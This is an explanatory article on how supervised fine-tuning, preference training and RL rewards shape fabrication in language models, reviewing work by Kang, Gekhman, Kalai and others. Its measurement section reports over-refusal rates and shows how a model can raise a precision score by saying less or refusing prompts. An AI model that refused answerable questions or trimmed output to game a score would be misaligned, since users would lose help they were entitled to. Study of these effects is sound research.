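# How fine-tuning objectives and training changes affect fabrication in language models

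## How are language models fine-tuned, and what counts as a fabrication?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Software picks one token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again until the answer is complete. A fabrication is content that a model presents as fact although neither real-world facts nor any document supplied with the question support it. Most papers call this hallucination. Some fabrications originate in the first and largest phase of training, while others arise or become more frequent in fine-tuning, the later phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

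### From text predictor to assistant

In the first phase, pre-training, the model is trained on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the token that actually follows more probable. The result is called a base model. What it can recall from its weights, without looking anything up, is called its parametric knowledge.

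A base model continues text, which is different from answering questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes that a base model might follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. He also gave the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. It produced George W. Bush, then continued with text about a senator, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned assistant, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Both models could recall the fact, but they differed in what else they wrote.

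Fine-tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the base model to reproduce those answers. The next stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and shifts probability towards the better one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics, the reward can simply depend on whether the final result is correct. How much reward "I don't know" receives under such a scheme matters a good deal for fabrication.

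Fine-tuning recipes vary in the amount of data they use and the order of their stages. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 assistant, used roughly 10,000 SFT examples. The Tülu 3 recipe used about a million, followed by about a million preference pairs and an RL stage on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had a short SFT stage, a long RL run, a second round of SFT on around 800,000 samples and then more RL. In 2026, some developers train several specialist models from a shared SFT stage, then train a single model to acquire all their skills. With so many steps, an outsider can rarely tell which one made a deployed model fabricate more. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by running one stage at a time on a small open base model, though this setup differs somewhat from the systems people use.

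### The fine-tuning loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. SFT uses the same one as pre-training, the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt *x* and a target answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, it is

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})
$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and *p* for the probability the model gives to the next target token, given the prompt and the part of the answer that precedes it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. The less probable the token, the more it adds.

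For example, the prompt might be "In which country is Timbuktu?" and the training answer "It is in Mali." The calculation below counts each word as one token and uses invented probabilities.

| Target token | Probability | Minus natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| in | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Mali | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| . | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The terms add up to about 2.38, and the mean over five tokens is 0.48. Two thirds of the total comes from "Mali", the only token that carries the fact. If training raises its probability to 0.80 and leaves the others unchanged, the mean loss falls to 0.20. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true, or for whether the model could have produced it beforehand. If the person writing the training data had written "Chad", the same procedure would have made "Chad" more probable. Some researchers conclude that the loss rewards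 guessing, a claim that needs separate examination.

The sum normally covers the answer and leaves out the prompt, a practice known as masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise questions. In longer conversations, developers differ on whether to count every reply by the assistant or only the last. When a model calls a search engine, the text also contains the search results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, says these must have a weight of exactly zero. Otherwise training would make the model more likely to write search results itself, including ones that no search engine returned.

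### Three failures under one name

The word hallucination covers at least three failures, and a result about one of them is easily mistaken for a result about all.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They explicitly distinguish it from errors that stem from gaps in what pre-training taught. Applying this definition requires comparing the model's answers before and after fine-tuning, since a single wrong answer does not reveal whether the model ever had the right one.

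A model can also invent an answer when it should have abstained, meaning declined to answer or said that it does not know. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from Meta, gives the example of a request for information about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong. A fabricating model describes the store's unique collection of novels when it should say that the store does not exist.

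The remaining failure occurs when an answer should rest on a supplied document but disagrees with it. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa. Faithfulness means agreement with the supplied document, so the summary would be unfaithful even if the passage were wrong.

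Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Huang and colleagues include any answer that contradicts verifiable facts. Bang and colleagues object to this, defining a hallucination as a departure from the model's training data or its input and treating correctness about the world as a separate matter, factuality. By their definition, a model trained on text up to September 2023 does not hallucinate if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is false because the Paris games have since taken place, but it matches the training data. Conversely, if a supplied document puts the 2024 games in Cape Town and the question asks where they were according to the document, "Paris" is true but unfaithful to the input. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition determines what a benchmark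 measures.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A method that protects old facts during fine-tuning does not change the answer about Storyhouse. Training a model to abstain may stop it from inventing bookshops but, as Bang and colleagues note, does not add to its knowledge. Neither method helps much with the Nile summary, where the correct information was already in the prompt.

There is direct evidence that a model can answer more questions correctly without getting better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (weights) and found that size had almost no effect on abstention. On questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, the models that gave more correct answers tended to abstain less well. On mathematics problems with missing information, they tended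 to abstain better, so the relation depends on the kind of question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain.

### How researchers measure each failure

**Closed-book accuracy.** In a closed-book test, the model answers questions without looking anything up. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short questions, each with a single undisputed answer. A grading model marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. These grades are used to calculate the share of all questions that the model answered correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. The F-score is the harmonic mean of these two shares.

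The F-score can hide how often a model gives false answers. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and attempted nearly all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and left 35.0% unattempted. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4 to 35.0, despite giving far more false answers. Wei and colleagues describe an alternative that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention. With a penalty of one point, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score about −7 per hundred questions and GPT-4o about −23. Both models are long out of date, but *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, has the same scoring problem because it keeps the same grades and F-score.

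To detect lost facts, researchers test the model only on things the base model knew. Kaplan and colleagues ask each question under several prompts, keep the questions that the model gets right every time, hold some of them out of training, and track accuracy on this held-out set during fine-tuning. Grading also introduces some error. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) checked automatic graders on 384 labelled answers and found that language-model judges rejected 16% to 20% of the correct ones. If fine-tuning changes how a model phrases its answers, part of an apparent loss of knowledge could therefore be grading error.

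**Supported claims.** Longer answers mix true and false statements, so a single grade says little about them. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, break an answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check every claim against a chosen source such as Wikipedia. For an answer *y* with the set of claims *A*, and a source *C*, the score is

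$$
f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\mathbf{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]
$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not. A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts it answers. The method assumes that support is a clear yes or no, that all claims matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they come reasonably close to meeting these conditions. ChatGPT, in its 2023 version, scored 58.3%. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source successor with the same two steps of extracting claims and checking them.

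FActScore measures only precision, the share of a model's claims that are supported, so a model can raise its score by saying less. Suppose a model writes a biography with ten claims, six of them supported. After further training, it makes only five claims, four of them supported. Its score rises from 60% to 80%, even though the biography now contains two fewer supported claims.

| | Claims | Supported | Share supported | Recall@10 | F1@10 |
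|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 6 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After | 5 | 4 | 80% | 40% | 53% |

The score rises by twenty points, although the reader gets two fewer true statements and the model has learned nothing about the person. This is a realistic worry because Min and colleagues found that claims late in an answer are wrong more often than early ones, so cutting off the end raises the score. Declining whole prompts has a similar effect. A model with eight claims in ten supported for a film star and two in ten for an obscure chemist averages 50%. If it refuses to write about the chemist, it scores 80%. Many readers would welcome that refusal, but nobody could tell from the score alone whether the model had refused a prompt or gained knowledge.

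The last two columns of the table show a common correction. Recall@K divides the number of supported claims by a fixed target K, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Bang and colleagues use K = 32 for long answers, and their ranking of models changes with the measure. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than Qwen2.5-14B on precision (65.2% to 52.8%) but lower on F1@32 (58.5% to 60.1%).

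Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as **abstention** if it doesn't answer directly but instead admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty or points out what is wrong with the question. Their benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Each one has no known answer, rests on a false premise, depends on personal opinion, lacks necessary details, leaves the user's intention unclear or concerns events after the model's training. Abstention recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that fall on such questions. Here too, a language model judges the responses. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are hard to trust.

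A model that refuses every question has perfect abstention recall, so researchers also need to measure over-refusal, which is abstaining on questions the model could have answered correctly. HalluLens reports a false refusal rate on short questions drawn from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 405B refused 56.8% of them and got 26.8% of the rest wrong, while GPT-4o refused 4.1% and got 45.2% of the rest wrong. The false refusal rate probably overstates over-refusal because it is based on the assumption that a model can remember everything in Wikipedia. The models must have refused some questions they would have got wrong.

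**Faithfulness.** For answers based on documents, the check compares each statement only with the supplied text. RAGTruth, a widely used dataset for this purpose, contains model answers in which human annotators have marked the unsupported words. The FActScore formula can also measure faithfulness if *C* is the supplied document instead of Wikipedia. Neither method penalizes a model for repeating an error in its source, so the source's accuracy needs a separate test.

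## Does the standard fine-tuning loss teach a model to guess?

In a 2023 talk at Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that supervised fine-tuning can cause fabrication because it takes no account of which facts the base model has already learned. According to the news site The Decoder, he described a base model as a graph of facts taken from its training text, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on this graph. Training the model to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for the genre of Star Wars does no harm if the graph contains the genre, because the model only learns to state a fact it can already recall. But if the graph doesn't include the spin-off film about Han Solo, training the model to answer "Solo" when asked for the film's title teaches it to supply a title when it has none to recall.

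In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a note written in April, Goldberg (2023) makes this argument only about questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. He considers SFT very effective for tasks based on a supplied text. When a training answer lies beyond the model's knowledge, he argues, the model may just memorise that question-answer pair, which is harmless but not much use, since developers want fine-tuning to carry over to new questions. Or it may generalise from the pair and learn to make up answers. Developers can't simply leave such pairs out, because they don't know what the model knows.

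Schulman predicted that training a small model on answers written by a larger one would make it fabricate more, because many of the answers contain facts the small model doesn't know. Goldberg added that the small model may also learn to abstain on questions it could have answered, because the larger model abstained on them.

Neither of them offered measurements, and readers of Goldberg's note objected. One argued that if fine-tuning updates all the weights, it adds the missing fact to the model's knowledge, just as pre-training does. Another pointed to a figure in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper in which SFT models hallucinated less than base models, and less than models trained further with RL. A third replied that the figure pools models of different sizes, and that SFT models hallucinated less than RL models only at the largest size. This reply did not address the comparison with base models.

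### What the gradient does

The mathematics supports part of the argument. A model computes a raw score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$
p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}
$$

For a target token *y*, the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores are

$$
\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad (j \neq y)
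$$

To lower the loss, training pushes the target token's score up in proportion to 1 minus its probability, *p*_y, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability.

| Probability of the target token | Loss | Upward push on its score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A token the model gave a very low probability gets almost ten times the push of one it gave a high probability. Unfamiliar facts therefore produce the largest pushes on the scores, but how far the weights move also depends on the rest of the network and on the optimiser, the procedure that turns derivatives into weight changes. A low probability doesn't prove that a fact is unfamiliar, because a familiar fact phrased oddly produces the same push.

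Guessing comes from the combined effect of many unfamiliar examples, not from large updates alone. For example, a model might be fine-tuned on questions about the birth months of people the base model has never come across. The names don't indicate the month, so until the model memorises individual people, the best it can do is use the same month probabilities for everyone. Averaged over these questions, the derivative of the loss with respect to July's score is *p* − *q*, where *p* is the model's probability for July and *q* is the share of the questions with July as the answer. This is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If all months are equally common, the model ends up giving each a probability of one twelfth, at a loss of about 2.48, and every answer it generates is a random month.

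"I don't know" appears in none of these training answers, so training lowers its probability for as long as it has any left. In this sense the loss does teach guessing, but only because of the answers in the data. If the annotators had written "I don't know" for every one of these people, the same loss would have moved all the probability to that answer.

### Changing only the unfamiliar examples

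Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested this prediction in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They define a "blind guess" as the single distribution of answers that would give the lowest total loss if the model used it for every unfamiliar training example. They hypothesize that a fine-tuned model falls back on this distribution when a new question is unfamiliar.

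They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. To identify unfamiliar questions, they showed the base model a few solved examples and then asked it each question. On TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, they sampled twelve answers to each question and called it unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, they called a question unfamiliar if the loss on the correct letter exceeded 0.36. That means the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 0.70, so the unfamiliar group included questions on which it favored the correct answer.

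The MMLU experiment used two training sets, each with half familiar and half unfamiliar questions. In the first, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for both kinds of question. In the second, the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached a quarter for each letter, while the second model's approached half for B and half for C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

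The TriviaQA experiment compared models trained on three sets of answers. As test questions became less familiar, a model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers, while a model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions did so more often. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and its rate of abstention did not vary with how familiar the test question was. So which training questions had "I don't know" answers mattered more than how many did.

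The same pattern appeared under RL. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. A random guess among four letters earns −1.75 points on average, which is better than abstaining when abstaining earns −3 but worse when it earns 0. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed under the first scheme and abstained under the second. Goldberg had pointed out that RL cannot reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it, but in both cases SFT had already taught the model to abstain some of the time.

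Checking every claim during RL was too slow for longer answers, so the researchers trained reward models, networks that predict the score an answer would get, with 2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one. They compared two versions. The standard one learned from GPT-3.5's answers, which contained true claims that Llama 2 could not identify as true, so it learned to predict high scores on unfamiliar topics. The conservative one learned from Llama 2's own answers, which were mostly false on unfamiliar topics, so it predicted low scores there by default. The figures below are the average share of true claims.

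| Training method | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Shorter answers alone do not explain the gain, since the conservative version made at least as many true claims as the SFT model. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy, while the conservative version described a series of short films featuring puppets. FActScore both supplied the training labels and graded the results, so some of the gain could reflect biases in that tool.

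These experiments are good evidence that unfamiliar training examples control what a model does when it lacks an answer. They used one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, trained for one narrow task at a time, and Kang and colleagues leave open what happens with partly familiar questions. Because the experiments compare fine-tuned models only with one another, they don't show whether ordinary SFT makes a model fabricate more than its base version did. They also don't address damage to facts the model already had, which a purely behavioural account does not explain.

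### Exposure bias

Before chatbots were common, researchers had also identified exposure bias, a mismatch between how the loss trains a model and how the model generates text. During training, the model always continues the correct text of the target answer, a procedure called teacher forcing. When it generates text, it continues its own words, including any mistakes. If it starts an answer with "Timbuktu is in Chad, whose capital is", it will probably continue with "N'Djamena", which fits the mistake. The training answers contain no false starts, so they don't show the model how to recover from one.

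Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for the effect in systems that translate German into English. They trained the systems on medical text and tested them on medical text, software texts, law, the Koran and subtitles. Human annotators counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, one system translated a Koranic warning about those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines." The annotators found hallucinations in 1% to 2% of medical translations and 33% to 35% of translations from the other domains.

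They then continued training with a method called minimum risk training, in which the system writes several translations and learns to favour those closer to a human reference. The hallucination rate on text outside medicine fell from 35% to 29% in one configuration and from 33% to 26% in another. The original system had given random medical sentences about the same probability, word by word, as the correct translation, except in the first few words. This may explain why the extra training helped, because after a wrong start, the original system's later probabilities did little to prevent it from continuing.

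Most of the hallucinations remained, however. Minimum risk training also scores whole translations, which ordinary training does not, so the prefixes may not account for all of the improvement. Hallucination rates differed far more between medical and other text than between the two training methods. These translation systems were built for a single task, so the percentages do not apply to today's assistants. The study is most useful for showing that a training method can amplify errors caused mainly by unfamiliar input.

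### Fabrication before fine-tuning

The main objection to blaming the fine-tuning loss is that base models already fabricate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that, under certain conditions, base models must fabricate even if every sentence in their training text is true.

The proof connects writing with a yes-or-no task. Take a collection of statements, half of them valid and half of them random plausible errors, and use the base model to sort them. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. In the simplest version, without prompts, the model's rate of generating errors satisfies

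$$
\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta
$$

Here err_iiv is the share of statements the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" is short for "Is it valid?"), and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. For a birthday that appears nowhere in the training text, no method can tell the right date from the wrong ones, so err_iiv is high. The second term is small because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one.

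The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show why cross-entropy keeps δ small. If it were large, scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would reduce the loss, and training would normally make that change.

For a concrete rate, they assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a fixed set and unrelated to the answers to other questions. There is only one way to write it. New questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, and "I don't know" is always a valid response. With *N* training examples, the following then holds with a probability of at least 99%:

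$$
\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta
$$

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by *N*, and |*E*_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. If a fifth of the examples are birthdays that appear once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. The corrections matter in small samples. With 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates per question, the bound is about 18% minus δ. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, so the bound is negative and gives no information about the error rate.

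The rule uses the facts seen once to estimate how many were never seen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If ten birthday mentions include four of Einstein's, three of Curie's and one each for three other people, the estimated chance that the next mention is of somebody new is three in ten. The errors come from people whose birthdays were never mentioned, though the rule is easy to misread as a claim that models forget whatever they saw only once.

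Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in simulations that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once, as predicted. They also deliberately miscalibrated the model by repeating some training examples. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved hallucination in some cases. According to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which reuses the setup, the model was a bigram model, which predicts each item from the one before it. The result confirms the logic of the bound but provides little evidence about its size in a large model.

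Other replies question how much the theory covers. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier version of the bound, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), has no prompts and defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text can produce. The 2025 version adds prompts and abstention but still assumes error-free text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) accepts that better calibration and abstention help, but objects that they do nothing about errors from a wrong internal picture of the world. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the most relevant reply for the fine-tuning question, points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive to answer anyway, but don't separate them in an experiment.

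### What remains for fine-tuning to explain

The bound and Schulman's argument concern the same loss at different stages. In pre-training text, people who write about birthdays usually give a date. A base model that reproduces this pattern will also give dates for unseen people. It could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know" for them, but that answer would then be more frequent than it is in the text, and δ would be large. Changing the pre-training loss to favour abstention is conceivable, but Vempala, quoted in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, warns that it might have other undesirable consequences.

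Fine-tuning does not have to preserve the calibration that the bound depends on. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample, they describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". They think finished assistants still guess largely because benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. So pre-training can explain why an assistant doesn't know someone's birthday, but it does not force the assistant to invent one. Kang and colleagues changed how models respond to questions they can't answer by relabelling the unfamiliar training examples.

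However, a model that abstains when its confidence is low also withholds some correct answers, because confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only imperfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Reducing that error rate to 5% by withholding the answers the model is less confident in also discards 52% of the correct ones.

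The theory also doesn't cover facts that a model loses during fine-tuning or estimate how much fabrication ordinary SFT adds. Measuring the increase requires training the same base model on different amounts of unfamiliar material and testing each version on facts the base model knew before fine-tuning.

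## What happens when the training answers contain facts the model does not know?

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of PaLM 2-S, the middle size of a Google model family from 2023, on different training sets. The sets were equal in size but had different shares of facts that the base model could not recall. The copies were then tested on other questions. Unknown facts did little harm if training stopped early. Once the model had learned them, it gave wrong answers to many questions that it could answer before.

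### Sorting facts by what the base model can recall

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions with short answers built from Wikidata, an open database of facts. Gekhman and colleagues trained on twelve kinds of question, such as where a place is or who someone married. They dropped questions with more than one correct answer. They also removed overlaps between the training and test sets, so a model had to answer test questions from what it learned in pre-training.

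SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) is a procedure for estimating what the base model could recall. The model answers each question under ten different prompts, each beginning with four solved questions of the same kind. Under every prompt it gives one greedy answer, built from the most probable token at each step, and 16 sampled answers, in which less probable tokens sometimes appear. This produces 170 answers per question and more than 15 million for the whole dataset. Each question's category depends on which of its answers are correct.

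| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | Some correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

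About a third of the questions were Unknown and about a quarter were HighlyKnown.

A question the model can answer may still be labeled Unknown, either by chance or because the model words a correct answer differently from the dataset. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that their automatic comparison had marked wrong, and 90 were wrong. After fine-tuning, none of the models trained on a single category or on the natural mix answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so the label was right for nearly all of those questions. With fewer than ten prompts, more answerable questions were labeled Unknown.

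Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts, although these would certainly have been new to the model. They did so because a false birthplace for Barack Obama would contradict something the model already knows, and facts about made-up people would represent only a small share of new facts. Most new facts concern a subject the model has already come across.

### Early stopping and fifty epochs

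Each training set held 6,142 examples, and the share of Unknown examples ranged from 0% to 100% across sets. Gekhman and colleagues updated all of the model's weights for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which time the model answered every training question correctly. After each epoch, they measured accuracy on a separate development set. The model did best on that set after 5 to 10 epochs, and keeping that version is called early stopping.

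The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones (the other three categories together). At the early stopping point, it had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Although cross-entropy loss pushes hardest on improbable tokens, Unknown facts are slower to learn because their answers start from a very low probability and the other training examples give no clue to them. A Known example mostly requires the model to produce an answer it already has.

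Unknown examples might do harm themselves, or they might just take the place of more useful ones. To find out which, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the training with the Unknown examples removed and not replaced. At early stopping, removing them made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 epochs, the models trained with Unknown examples were less accurate than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Training for 50 epochs on Known examples alone reduced accuracy very little, so the length of training does not by itself explain the damage.

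They also trained on sets drawn from a single category. The table gives test accuracy in percent at early stopping and after 50 epochs. The natural mix has the four categories in the same proportions as the full dataset.

| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
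| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

The base model answered every HighlyKnown test question correctly under all ten prompts. The model trained only on Unknown examples still answered 95.6% of them correctly at early stopping, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. Between those two points, its accuracy on Unknown test questions rose from 0.6% to 3.2%. The experiment does not show whether the lost facts were erased from the weights or whether the model still stored them but no longer produced them. Gekhman and colleagues count both cases as hallucination.

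Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data, such as who founded a company or wrote a book. The drop was up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 points on the kinds the model had trained on. Learning unfamiliar locations, for example, can make a model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model picks up a general habit of giving answers that its own knowledge doesn't support.

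Replacing the Unknown answers with "I don't know" also prevented most of the damage. With a training set that was half Known and half Unknown, the ordinarily trained model answered every test question, with 43.0% accuracy at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The model trained on the relabelled data answered 58.7% of the questions at early stopping and 55.6% after 50 epochs, and 61.8% of its answers were correct at both points. Per 100 test questions, it gave about 36 correct and 22 wrong answers at early stopping, compared with 43 and 57 for the ordinarily trained model. It fabricated much less, but withheld some answers it could have given correctly.

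Early stopping takes the least work of these remedies because developers don't have to sort facts by whether the model knows them. Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well when developers train on many tasks at once, since each task may have a different best stopping point.

### A formula for the damage

To put numbers on the relation, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear regression to results from every epoch of every training run:

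$$
\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Unknown}}}{|D|}
$$

Here |*D*| is the size of the training set, and the two *N*s are the numbers of Known and Unknown training examples that the model has learned to answer correctly. Suppose half the training set is Known and half is Unknown. If the model has learned all of the Known half and none of the Unknown half, the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. If training continues until the model has learned both halves, the formula subtracts 4.15 and gives 36.4%. This is slightly below the 36.9% for a model that has learned neither half, so learning the Unknown half more than cancels the benefit of learning the Known half.

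The line fits well, accounting for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). For the held-out kinds of question, the two coefficients shrink to 3.2 and −3.0, and R² is 0.95. These R² values overstate the strength of the evidence, because successive epochs of one run resemble each other and are not independent. The number of Unknown facts learned also rises with training time, so the regression alone cannot separate their effects. The runs without Unknown examples are better evidence for separating them. The formula understates the harm at the extreme, predicting 28.6% accuracy for a model that has learned an entirely Unknown training set, when the measured accuracy was 25.8%.

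### Why partly known facts made the best training data

Even if unknown facts do harm, training on the facts the model knew best did not give the highest accuracy. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave 43.6% accuracy at early stopping, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown examples. Nearly all of the gain came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%, while accuracy on HighlyKnown questions barely fell.

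A MaybeKnown fact is one that the base model recalls under some prompts and misses under others. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model needs such examples in training to handle similar facts later. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that a HighlyKnown answer probably already has a high probability, so its loss is low and training on it changes the weights only slightly. A MaybeKnown answer leaves more room for improvement, and because the model already has the fact, training can make its recall more reliable without adding new knowledge. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that fine-tuning mainly teaches a style or format. The result counts against a strong form of this hypothesis, because HighlyKnown examples teach the format as well as any others.

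With early stopping, the model trained on the natural mix scored 43.5%, about the same as the model trained on MaybeKnown examples, so a developer who stops early may gain little from sorting the data. After 50 epochs, the natural-mix model had dropped to 41.8%, while the MaybeKnown model had barely changed.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, tried to build on this finding with two newer open models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained each model on MaybeKnown questions, sorted all the facts again, and then trained on whatever was now MaybeKnown, mixed with some HighlyKnown facts to limit forgetting. The first stage raised Qwen2's accuracy from 29.9% to 33.0% and Llama 3's from 31.6% to 39.2%. The second stage added only 0.8 and 0.4 points. Li and colleagues report accuracy from whichever epoch scored best on the test set, so gains this small may partly reflect luck.

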